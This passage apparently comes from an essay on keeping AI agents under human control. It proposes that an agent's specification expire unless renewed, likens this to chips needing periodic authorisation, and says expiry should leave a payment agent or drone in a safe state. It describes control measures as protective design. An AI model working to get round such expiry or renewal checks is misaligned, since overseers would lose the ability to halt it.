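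The whole specification could also expire after a few months unless somebody renewed it. Perez describes a similar idea for computer chips, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. But expiry also stops the system, so it has to leave the system in a safe state. For the payment agent, it should take effect when no payments are waiting at the bank. For the drone, it should prevent the next take-off without affecting a flight in progress.
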